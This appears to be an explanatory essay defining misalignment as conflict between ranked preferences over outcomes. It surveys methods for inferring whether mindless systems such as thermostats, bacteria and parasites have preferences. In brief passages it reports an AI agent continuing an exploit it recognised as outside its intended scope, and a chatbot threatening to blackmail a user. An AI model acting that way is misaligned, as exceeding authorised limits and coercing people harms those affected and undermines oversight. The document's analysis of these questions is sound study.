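# Misalignment as conflict over outcomes, with or without intelligence

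## What it means to call two systems misaligned

Two systems are misaligned when they have conflicting preferences over how the world turns out. A system may be a person, a firm, a computer program, an animal or a virus, and neither has to be intelligent. A parasite and its host can be misaligned in the same sense as a company and a dishonest manager. The word is best known from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where it usually refers more narrowly to a machine whose goals differ from those of the people who built it or use it.

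Here, an outcome is a way the world may turn out, described in enough detail that the systems in question can rank it against others. A preference is an ordering of outcomes that predicts what a system steers towards when conditions change. A system can have preferences without feeling, thought or awareness, but claiming that a mindless thing has such an ordering requires evidence. Two systems are in conflict when one ranks outcome x above outcome y, the other ranks y above x, and at least one of them can affect which happens.

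Opposed rankings produce a conflict only if at least one party can influence the outcome. Suppose a farmer hopes for rain on Saturday and a couple getting married in the next village hope for sun. Their rankings are opposed, but neither party can affect the weather, so there is no conflict. If the farmer hires a plane to seed the clouds, a conflict begins, though nobody's wishes have changed.

Misalignment is also a relation, like being taller, so a system has to be misaligned with something. *The self-unalignment problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that what aligning an AI means in practice depends on the system it is being aligned with. The post also models a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share one picture of the world, so misalignment can exist within what looks like a single system.

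### Difference and conflict

Comparing goals by their wording is unreliable, because the same words can describe opposed rankings of outcomes. Immanuel Kant had a joke about Francis I of France, who pledged to the Emperor Charles V that he wished for whatever Charles wished for, which was Milan. Each king would say "I want Milan", but "I" refers to a different man each time, so Francis prefers a French Milan to an imperial one and Charles prefers the reverse. Two copies of one program, each built to gather as much as it can for itself, would be opposed in the same way.

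Two systems can have different preferences without being in conflict. In the nursery rhyme, Jack Sprat can eat no fat and his wife can eat no lean. If neither minds what the other eats, both most prefer the outcome in which he has the lean and she has the fat. Their different tastes produce a conflict only when something forces a single result on both of them, such as when they have to eat the same thing.

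*Theories of conflict*, a set of working lectures by the Norwegian peace researcher Galtung, draws the line in much the same place. It treats conflict as the pursuit of incompatible goals, meaning goals where achieving one impedes achieving another. The kings' goals are incompatible by this test because only one of them can have Milan, but the Sprats' goals are compatible. Galtung also cautions against picturing the two sides as forces that fight each other, because this implies more consciousness than incompatibility requires. This matters here because the definition of misalignment also has to cover parasites.

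### Three strengths of conflict

"Conflict" can mean anything from disagreement over one pair of outcomes to opposition over all of them, and an invented example shows the different degrees. A reservoir with a sluice gate feeds a farmer's field, and careless use of the gate floods a nearby road. Four people care about the result. The farmer cares most about the field and next about the road. The road-keeper has the opposite priorities. A rival grower wants the farmer's crop to fail but drives on the road, so wants it kept dry. A saboteur ranks the outcomes in the reverse of the farmer's order. The numbers give each person's ranking, with 1 as the best.

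| Outcome | Farmer | Road-keeper | Rival grower | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field watered, road dry | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Field watered, road flooded | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Field parched, road dry | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Field parched, road flooded | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The farmer and the road-keeper agree on the best and worst outcomes but rank the middle two in opposite order. This *single opposed pair* is enough for them to count as misaligned under the definition, but they have no conflict while the best outcome is achievable.

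The farmer and the rival grower have *rival first choices*, meaning no outcome ranks first for both, so at least one of them must settle for less. They still share an interest in the road and could sensibly split the cost of draining it.

The farmer and the saboteur are in *full opposition*, meaning that they rank the outcomes in exactly reverse order, so no outcome is better than another for both of them. Both might still prefer a middling outcome to a coin toss between the extremes. A ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than the next, which is one reason to use numerical measures.

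Full opposition always includes rival first choices, provided the two are not indifferent to everything, and rival first choices always include an opposed pair. Let a be the farmer's favourite and b the rival's. If no outcome is a favourite of both, the farmer must rank a above b and the rival must rank b above a. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the farmer and the road-keeper show. The strength of the condition two systems meet also does not measure how much they disagree. Two people who rank a thousand outcomes identically except for the order of the top two have rival first choices but disagree about very little.

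The same table shows how beliefs and means enter a choice. The farmer can only choose an outcome indirectly, by setting the gate, and picks a setting by combining a ranking of outcomes with a belief about what each setting will do. Suppose that a half-open gate would water the field and leave the road dry, and that both the farmer and the road-keeper rank this result first. The farmer knows what a half-open gate would do, but the road-keeper believes it would cause a flood, so the farmer opens the gate halfway and the road-keeper shuts it. Their struggle over the gate comes from a disagreement about facts, which an inspection of the drainage ditch would resolve.

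Suppose next that both understand the ditch, and that leaving the gate half open overnight would work as well as opening it fully for an hour at dawn. If each insists on a different method, they disagree about means, provided the field and the road are all they care about. If the road-keeper would lose an hour's sleep with the dawn method, the outcomes should include sleep, and the table needs more rows.

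If the ditch silts up, every gate setting that waters the field also floods the road. The farmer opens the gate, the road-keeper shuts it, and more information won't reconcile them. The silt has changed which outcomes they can reach, but they rank the outcomes as they did before. Galtung uses "transcendence" for the reverse change, in which people alter what is possible so that goals that excluded each other can both be met. Dredging the ditch would do this. The table would still include the pair of outcomes they rank in opposite order, but that disagreement would no longer matter.

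### Intelligence, danger and harm

The road-keeper would face the same conflict if a valve replaced the farmer and opened whenever the soil was dry, however wet the road was. The valve is not intelligent, but the usual definitions of intelligence explain why this makes no difference. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) adopts the definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition leaves open which goals the agent has. A more intelligent farmer gets the field watered more often and in worse weather, but intelligence alone does not settle whether the field should come before the road.

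One objection is that, in practice, a system that understands more may come to prefer different things. Thorstad (2026) relies on this idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He told GPT-4o, an already dated language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable models are less prone to pursue a badly stated goal to the letter.

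The evidence is thin, because a system's answer to a hypothetical question is not the same as what it steers towards when it acts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a case that points the other way. During the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that its peers were doing it anyway, and concluded that they should continue. The agent understood the limit, but that did not lead it to stop. Whether intelligence tends to shift preferences in a particular direction is an open empirical question, and the definition is more useful because it doesn't assume an answer.

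Misalignment does not depend on ability, so it cannot be the same thing as danger. If the saboteur is locked in a cell with no view of the reservoir, he is harmless. He and the farmer are still misaligned, because he ranks the outcomes in the opposite order and the farmer can still affect what happens to the field.

Harm can also occur without misalignment. Großmann borrows an example from predictive policing. More officers in a district observe more crime there, the forecasting model learns from those observations, and it sends still more officers. This loop can escalate even though nobody involved wants it to. Harm may also fall on someone outside the pair. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) thought it likely that AI would give one group of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources they do not care about. Such a system could be well aligned with its users,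 but its alignment with anyone who has a stake in those resources would have to be assessed separately.

Großmann also warns against judging misalignment in hindsight. If a bad result is enough to prove misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and no evidence can count against that explanation. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did grave damage, a judge who looked only at results would have to call that AI misaligned, whatever its makers wanted and however faithfully it served them. He proposes fixing the target of alignment before looking at the consequences. A system's ranking of outcomes also needs to be fixed in advance, because anyone who infers it from only the disputed outcome will find a conflict wherever there is damage.

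Economists model conflicting objectives with a principal who delegates a task to an agent. LaCroix reports a standard result: if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal would have done, even though their objectives conflict. For example, shareholders may want dividends while the chief executive would rather pay large bonuses to senior staff. If the shareholders could see every decision and prove it in court, they could write a contract that penalized the chief executive enough to deter the bonuses.

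Problems arise when the agent knows something the principal does not (a mechanic who recommends new parts), when the agent acts unobserved (a grocer who picks the oldest lettuce for an online order), or when both know the truth but no court can verify it. LaCroix adds that the result can be proved in an idealised model but may not hold in real dealings.

A contract of this sort manages a conflict without changing anyone's preferences. The chief executive would still most like to get the bonuses without the penalty, but the contract makes that outcome unavailable. Such a contract also works only if the other party responds to written penalties, so it can't manage a conflict with a tapeworm.

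LaCroix also describes the opposite case, in which one player picks a number, the other guesses it, and both get paid only if the guess is right. Their preferences are identical, but the guesser will still usually do something the first player would not have done. The players are not misaligned under the definition, because the guesser errs only from not knowing the number.

### Other uses of the word

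Writers on AI also use "misaligned" in several other senses, and whether a given pair counts as misaligned can depend on the sense used. An older one comes from intent alignment, which the researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2018. Under his definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A willing but clumsy assistant is still aligned, so Christiano also separates ability from alignment. Unlike the conflict definition, his applies only from the AI to its operator and requires the AI to try to serve. A wall clock is therefore not aligned with anyone under his definition, and it is not misaligned with anyone under the conflict definition either, because it does not rank outcomes.

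Some definitions of misalignment are based on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Its example is an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, which counts as misaligned because nobody intended the output. People can observe behaviour, but a threat in a chat window might come from a stable ordering of outcomes or from a garbled imitation of text in the training data, and these problems need different fixes. Under the conflict definition, whether the chatbot is misaligned remains undecided until someone finds out what it does when conditions change.

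*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies an even broader conception, under which an AI is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of what people want from it. This conception counts a translation program that makes mistakes as misaligned, so it includes incompetence. Thorstad quotes a narrower behavioural definition by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who counts unintended behaviour only when it arises from problems with the system's objectives. This comes close to the conflict definition, but it requires someone to have intended different behaviour, and hosts had no intentions for their parasites. Thorstad himself uses the desirability of a system's goals from a human point of view, which also requires one member of every pair to be human.

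*Alignment Games* (2026), a paper on people who work together with AI, uses "conceptual misalignment" to mean that collaborators interpret the concepts behind a shared task differently, often without noticing because they use the same words. For example, two people may both want a "simple" poster but picture different posters. If they would agree once they saw the drafts, their preferences did not conflict.

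*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) offers the most developed recent rival definition, which requires delegation. An alignment problem can arise when a human delegates a task to an AI and either the AI's objective function (the quantity it is built to optimise) differs from the human's true objective, or one side has information the other lacks. The number-guessing game would now qualify if the guesser were a machine, but the parasite would not, because nobody delegated anything to it.

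LaCroix includes the second condition because unequal information can produce an alignment problem even when the objective function captures the human's goals perfectly. But it helps to keep the two conditions separate when deciding what to do next, because more information can correct ignorance but won't resolve conflicting rankings of outcomes. LaCroix's other point, that one should ask for whom a system is aligned, also applies here, because an AI may serve the company that deploys it while working against the people it affects.

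Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) come nearest to the conflict definition in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. They treat misalignment as incompatibility between the goals of any two agents, human or artificial, and assess it separately for each "problem area". A pair can therefore be aligned in one area and misaligned in another, as the farmer and the rival grower are aligned on the road but misaligned on the crop.

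### Two objections

The definition seems to make almost everyone misaligned with everyone else. A diner wants a lower price than the restaurant owner does, and spouses disagree about the thermostat. Thorstad objects that a system would count as misaligned if it valued humans drinking green tea even slightly too much. He concludes that an argument from misalignment to catastrophe needs a far stronger notion of misalignment, and he offers two candidates. In one, the system gives much too little weight to some ways humans could lose power. In the other, it values some goal so highly that achieving it outweighs the loss of human power altogether.

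The objection is right that most pairs of people have at least one opposed pair of outcomes that one of them can affect. Requiring a minimum amount of conflict before calling them misaligned would be a mistake, because any threshold depends on a judgement about how much conflict is tolerable, and that judgement varies with the stakes. The conflict definition draws no line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned". Kierans and colleagues quote two earlier writers on AI risk who asked where that line could fall.

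The diner and the owner both prefer a sale at the going price to no sale, but the diner wants a lower price and the owner a higher one. Calling them misaligned is less informative than saying which outcomes they dispute and how strongly their rankings oppose each other. A drawback of this reply is that "misaligned" no longer serves as a warning by itself. Anyone warning about a system must also show that the disputed outcomes are grave and that the system can bring them about.

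The other objection is that the definition wrongly counts enemies as misaligned. In *Conflict vs. Cooperation*, an essay in a personal newsletter, Bronston argues that a cancer is misaligned with the body because it is a part that has stopped serving the whole, whereas a virus is a separate system and so is in conflict with us. Bronston thinks the distinction matters for the response, since an immune system can recognise a pathogen more easily than a cancer cell.

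That difference is real, and in ordinary speech "misaligned" does suggest parts that ought to line up. But it concerns the pair's history and what one member owes the other, and a judge can record both without making them part of the test. Including them has an awkward result, which Bronston accepts. He regards AI as a separate system with its own goals, so an AI that worked against its makers would be in conflict with them and not misaligned. The word would then no longer fit the case that made it famous, and before applying it to any other case, we would have to settle whether an AI is a component of human society or a separate system.

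The word "conflict" also applies to parties that have no plans. *Three Modes of Conflict*, a paper in a management journal, uses it in its abstract for fights between enemy species, which it describes as mostly automatic. Under the conflict definition, the virus and the cancer both count as misaligned with the body if all three can be shown to have preferences.

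## Deciding whether a system without a mind has preferences

A judge can't ask a tapeworm what it prefers, as they could ask a person, so they have to infer its ranking of outcomes, if it has one, from what it does. Watching it once isn't enough, because it could have ended up where it is by accident, so the judge has to interfere with it.

The test has three steps. The first is to write down how the system might rank outcomes, before looking at the outcome in dispute. The second is to push the system away from the state it seems to favour, or block its usual route there, and see whether it still gets there. The third is to predict its behaviour twice, once from the ranking and once from a causal description of how its parts work. The system has a preference, in the sense used here, if the ranking predicts more than the causal description, or predicts as much in far fewer words. If both predict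 equally well at the same length, describing the system as having preferences adds nothing.

### A thermostat, a bacterium and a rock

A thermostat set to 20°C corrects most disturbances. If someone opens a window, it switches the heating on until the room is back at 20. If the room fills with guests, it switches the heating off. The ranking "nearer 20 is better" predicts both responses, but so does the rule "below 20, heating on; above 20, heating off", which is just as short. The ranking and the rule make different predictions if an electrician miswires the heater so that it blows cold air. The thermostat then keeps the heater on as the room gets colder, which the rule predicts but the ranking does not.

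*Foundations of human spatial problem solving* explains this difference by what counts as an error. In a system that follows a rule, an error is a wrong response to an input, whereas in a system with a goal, it is a wrong final state, which can prompt a correction. The thermostat with the miswired heater follows its rule, so the cold room doesn't count as an error and nothing corrects it.

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves up the gradient. If you move the food to the other side of the dish, the cell ends up there instead, though nobody could have predicted each turn along the way. You can predict the destination from four words, "more food is better". A full account of the cell's receptors and motors would take pages,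 although the short rule "tumble less while things improve" covers most of the behaviour.

The ranking also needs testing. The cell may be steering towards food or only towards a chemical that usually comes with food. An experimenter could find out by offering such cells an attractant they can't digest. If they gathered around it anyway, "more attractant is better" would describe their ranking more accurately than "more food is better".

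A rock fails this test for preferences, because if you push it to one side, it stays there. It falls when dropped, as it would if it preferred to be lower, but it will also sit for a century on a ledge an inch from a longer drop.

A marble in a bowl is a harder case, because it rolls back to the bottom however often someone flicks it. It even counts as an "optimizing system" in Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*. Flint defines this as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. But we can predict where the marble goes, and how fast, from gravity and the shape of the bowl, without assuming that it ranks outcomes. So a test for preferences has to check more than whether a system recovers from disturbances.

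The marble also lacks flexibility. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goals in biology, says even the simplest goal-seeking systems must show persistence and plasticity. Plasticity means reaching a goal in different ways. If someone glues a ridge across the bowl, the marble comes to rest against it, but a bacterium that meets a barrier tumbles and swims off in another direction.

In his definition, Flint deliberately treats the engine and the thing it acts on as one system, so the thermostat, heater and room count together. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this leaves open which part is the agent and which is its environment. This also limits the definition's use for judging misalignment, because misalignment is a relation between two systems. Knowing that a sheep and its liver flukes reliably settle into some joint state does not show which of them prefers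 it.

### The intentional stance

The comparison of two predictions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, the observer uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the *design stance*, the observer uses what the thing is for, and predicts, for example, that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, attributes beliefs and desires to it, and predicts what such an agent would do. For Dennett, successful prediction justifies the attribution, and the observer doesn't also need to find a purpose inside the thing.

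*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a parabola. Newton's laws give that curve directly, but a desire to reach the ground would not explain why the stone takes it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its goal and its rule are about equally simple to state. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is purely reactive when it runs without searching ahead. Yet a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

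A system can react mechanically to its inputs and still have a preference in this sense, as the Go network does. Every system has a physical description, so having one can't rule preferences out.

### Comparing the two descriptions with Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system as a *device*, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs, and as an *agent*, meaning a goal plus the actions that best serve it, with some rate of mistakes. For each description, they calculate how probable it made the observed actions, averaged over all the mappings or all the goals under consideration. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

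P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>),

where the two *M*s are the average probabilities. Averaging stops either description from winning merely by being flexible. A family of mappings that could fit anything spreads its probability thinly, so it assigns little to the behaviour that occurred.

The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. It could be described as an agent heading for one of the balloons, or as a device whose move depended on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. That gives a device 24 situations with four possible moves each, so there are about 280 trillion different devices. The table gives the improbability of each path under the two descriptions, converted from the paper's natural-log units into bits. A lower number means a better fit, and each bit of difference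 doubles the odds.

| Path of the triangle | As a device (bits) | As an agent (bits) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
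| Random moves for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, narrowly |

The straight path favours the agent description by about 940 to 1. The 66-step path shows that a clumsy system can still have a detectable goal, because even a poor route to a distant balloon is hard to explain as a simple reaction to nearby cells.

The other results depend heavily on which goals the observer considers. The path that changed balloons counts as an agent's only because the agent description allowed for rare changes of goal. Without them, the agent description scored 132.9 bits, worse than the device description. For the wall-following path, the list of goals contained only the four balloons, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues note, though, that a simple turning rule already explains that path well. They also call the final probability subjective because it depends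 on the observer's background knowledge.

### Changing what the system's actions do

Kenton and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the Bayesian comparison. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the plain description is already so short that a description in terms of a goal can't be shorter. The comparison also uses only what the system actually did, so it may lead us to attribute a goal to an object that produces an outcome by chance. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but we shouldn't conclude that it prefers a dry pipe.

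Their alternative is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes in response. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change that price if it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price. The rock stays as it was when the pipe is widened, so it is not an agent under this definition.

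Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so the mouse usually slides the wrong way, heading left becomes the better choice. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese will switch once it learns about the change.

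The mouse must have a chance to learn. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changing how the world works over many trials, which gives the mouse time to adapt, from changing one thing in a single trial after it has formed its habits. A system that does not respond to the one-off change may still have a preference. Their algorithm uses the many-trial experiments to identify which parts of a causal diagram are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

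A thermostat that has already been built fails this test, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater cooled the room instead of warming it. But if its designers had known the heater would do this, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The training process would produce different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished program usually no longer adapts.

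The bacterium falls in between. If its motors were altered so that each run carried it backwards, it would still climb the gradient, because it prolongs any run that improves conditions. If the alteration instead swapped running and tumbling, it would tumble when conditions improved and run when they got worse. It would then drift away from the food, and nothing in its rule would correct the drift. So the cell can cope with some changes in what its actions do, and its ranking is a reliable guide only within that range.

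*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition and calls it "functional agency" to distinguish it from agency that involves conscious experience. But the definition sorts systems only into agents and non-agents, and the result can depend on how the analyst draws the causal diagram. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues show that the mouse example can be drawn with or without separate variables for how the world works. The algorithm identifies an agent in only one of these diagrams, although both represent essentially the same situation.

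### Scoring a preference in bits

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. To calculate it, an observer picks the system's decisions and a candidate ranking, expressed as numerical utilities. The observer then models a system with that ranking at a range of competence levels, from random choice to perfect competence. For a single decision, the probability of each action in the model is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the best action becomes more likely. This is the most random behaviour possible at each level of competence, so the model includes no assumptions beyond the ranking and the level of success.

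The score is the predictive success of the best-fitting model, minus that of a random guess:

score = max over β of the average of [log₂ P<sub>β</sub>(action taken) − log₂(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of possible actions.

Suppose a thermostat can switch the heating on or off in a room that is equally often too cold and too warm. The candidate ranking puts "the room moves towards 20" above "the room moves away from 20". A random guess gives each action a probability of 1/2, so its average log-probability is log₂(1/2) = −1. If the thermostat is right 90% of the time, the best model gives the right action a probability of 0.9. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47, so the score is −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits per decision.

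| System | Best model | Random guess | Score (bits per decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, always right | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Thermostat, right 90% of the time | −0.47 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Thermostat, right half the time | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Thermostat, always wrong | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock, with one possible action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bits measure how strongly the evidence from a system's decisions favours the ranking over a coin toss. If a thermostat is always right, ten decisions favour the ranking by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. If it is right 90% of the time, ten decisions typically favour the ranking by about 40 to 1. The rock scores 0 because it has only one possible action, so a random guess also predicts that action with certainty.

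These scores measure how much better the ranking predicts behaviour than a random guess does. The mechanical rule "below 20, heating on" would also beat a random guess by 1 bit, so a high score shows that the behaviour is no accident but doesn't break the tie that Dennett noticed. A judge still has to compare the ranking with the best causal description.

The score is useful for judging misalignment partly because multiplying all the utilities by two, or adding ten to them, leaves it unchanged, so nobody can make a preference look stronger by choosing bigger numbers. It is also always 0 for an outcome that the system can't affect. This fits the idea that there is no conflict over weather nobody can influence, but it means that a score of 0 doesn't rule out a preference. For example, a couple who want sun for their wedding have a preference about the weather but score 0 on it.

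MacDermott and colleagues also tested the score on a simulated walker in a four-by-ten grid, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the walker towards the edge. The more often the walker moved at random, the lower its score. They then enlarged the goal from one square to four while keeping the walker's behaviour optimal. The score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (in natural-log units), because more ways of behaving now did well, so success was weaker evidence that the walker was aiming for the goal. When the method could search for the best-fitting ranking, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the stated one. Testing only a system's stated goal can therefore miss a better description of its behaviour.

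The score also can't distinguish what a system seeks for its own sake from what it seeks as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high on the intermediate state as on the target. For example, if a system aims at an outcome next week and can affect it only through what happens tomorrow, it will also appear to aim at what happens tomorrow.

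Newer measures do not necessarily come closer to preferences. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) scores an active system by how much its state *S* and action *A* together reveal about the next state *S′*:

*P* = MI(*S*, *A*; *S′*) / (H(*S*) + H(*A*) + H(*S′*)).

H measures how uncertain a quantity is, and MI, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula contains no ranking. Let *S* be the thermostat's reading before it acts and *S′* the reading afterwards. Suppose the thermostat always restores the room to exactly 20. *S′* then never varies, so there is no uncertainty to reduce, and *P* is 0. The measure gives a perfect thermostat the same score as a useless one, though it may be useful for studying how an agent and its environment are coupled.

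### Every behaviour fits some preference

All these methods face the objection that an inventive enough observer can find a preference behind any behaviour, such as a rock's preference for staying where it is. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) make this objection precise in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume that the observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer may then imagine any environment and any signal that marks success, and asks whether the system's behaviour is the best way to achieve success at least once. If it is, the observer can consistently treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and was pursuing that goal.

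McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good. They also prove that a behaviour is the *only* best one for some imagined environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that chance plays no part in it. One such environment makes success impossible as soon as the system departs from its actual behaviour. They call this a "no-go theorem" in a sense, because it implies that an observer couldn't pick out agents by any special behaviour.

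The attributed goal can even stay consistent as the system learns. If a behaviour is optimal for one imagined environment, after any new input it is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update resembles ordinary Bayesian learning, except that it also assumes the system has not yet succeeded, because actions taken after success make no difference to the goal.

Given the theorem, saying only that *some* ranking fits is uninformative. But a ranking that amounts to "do exactly what this system does" is no shorter than a full record of the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways to exclude it. One is to rank only outcomes outside the system's own actions, and the other is to penalise complicated rankings. The disturbance test does both and also requires the observer to write the ranking down beforehand. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework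 doesn't yet explain why some attributions are more natural than others, and suspect that limits on memory and computation will be part of the explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more stubborn problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). What a system does depends on its preferences and on how it turns preferences into actions, and an observer sees only the combined result. Consider two explanations of a thermostat that keeps a room at 20:

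- It ranks temperatures nearer 20 higher and always chooses the best action by its own ranking.
- It ranks temperatures nearer 20 lower and always chooses the worst action by its own ranking.

Both explanations predict the same behaviour under every disturbance, even a miswired heater, so further experiments can't show which is correct. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because replacing "higher" with "lower" and "best" with "worst" barely lengthens an explanation.

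The always-wrong thermostat in the table above has the same ambiguity. It scores 1 bit because the measure does not distinguish pursuing a ranking from pursuing its reverse. This hardly matters for many purposes, but it is serious for misalignment, since reversing one party's ranking can turn perfect agreement into full opposition. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version of their score that is negative when a system does worse than chance. This version helps once an observer has decided that working against a ranking counts as evidence against it, but the behaviour alone can't justify that decision.

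A judge therefore has to assume something about the system's competence, usually that it does better than chance at getting what it ranks higher. Evidence other than the behaviour itself often supports this assumption. Customers would have returned a thermostat that chilled cold rooms, and bacteria that fled from food would have left few descendants. The assumption is weakest for a system that is new, damaged or far from the conditions that shaped it. Separating a system's preferences from its beliefs is similarly difficult, since someone who walks away from water may dislike it or may not know it is there.

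### The charge of anthropomorphism

A different objection is that talk of preferences projects human psychology onto things that have none. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score describes only how well a system fits the model an observer chose for it. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, so its best behaviour and its random behaviour are identical. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives this stone 0, which Rajcic and Søgaard note is also the highest score it could get. The score would therefore be the same whether the stone had no goal or had one it couldn't pursue.

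They also ask how finely an observer should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may be after that piece, any cheese, protein or relief from hunger, and it may be after it now or only eventually. The observer can rule out some of these descriptions with more disturbances, such as replacing the cheddar with cream cheese or feeding the mouse first, but there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested.

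Examining a system's internals may not settle whether it has preferences. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The evidence is limited, because the tasks were artificial and a better method of reading the networks might have succeeded, but it is a reason not to expect that inspecting a system will reveal its goal.

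They are right that a preference, in the sense used here, is always relative to a set of outcomes and a rival description. But two observers who agree on these will get the same answer from the same behaviour, and both can turn out to be wrong when the system meets a new disturbance, which is enough to make the word useful. An observer should report the outcomes, the disturbances and the rival description along with the verdict.

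Some psychologists require much more before they call behaviour goal-directed. *GOALIATH*, a paper on theories of action, explains that Heyes and Dickinson want evidence that an animal knows how its behaviour leads to the outcome (the belief criterion) and in some way wants the outcome (the desire criterion). Approaching food does not by itself meet either criterion. These criteria suit research on minds, but misalignment as defined here requires only a ranking that predicts what the system steers towards. A parasite can have such a ranking without knowing or wanting anything.

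People can bring back the human associations without noticing. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, accept that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step accounts, need less computation and suggest useful hypotheses. They also warn that such explanations can leave out critical details and lead biologists to the wrong conclusions. For example, someone who reads that "the bacterium seeks food" might expect it to plan a route or remember where it ate yesterday, but neither follows from the ranking.

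### Organisms and genes

For things shaped by natural selection, biologists often use fitness, the expected success in leaving copies of genes, in place of a ranking of outcomes. The philosopher Samir Okasha says an evolved thing can be treated as an agent in this way only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they serve the same overall goal. A tapeworm's hooks keep it in the gut and its huge output of eggs spreads its offspring, so we can predict both traits from the goal of more surviving offspring. If half its traits helped it reproduce and the other half hindered it, no single ranking would predict what it did.

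Taken strictly, this condition would exclude almost every organism. *How many ways can you die?*, a paper on biological concepts of death, reports Okasha's reply that an organism can still qualify even though its unity of purpose sometimes breaks down. Some traits evolve by chance and bring no benefit, and others benefit something smaller than the organism, such as one of its genes. Unity of purpose is a matter of degree, like the accuracy of the thermostat that is right only 90% of the time. The more of a creature's traits an overall ranking fails to predict, the less useful the ranking is, and the more reason a judge has to look for separate preferences among the creature's parts.

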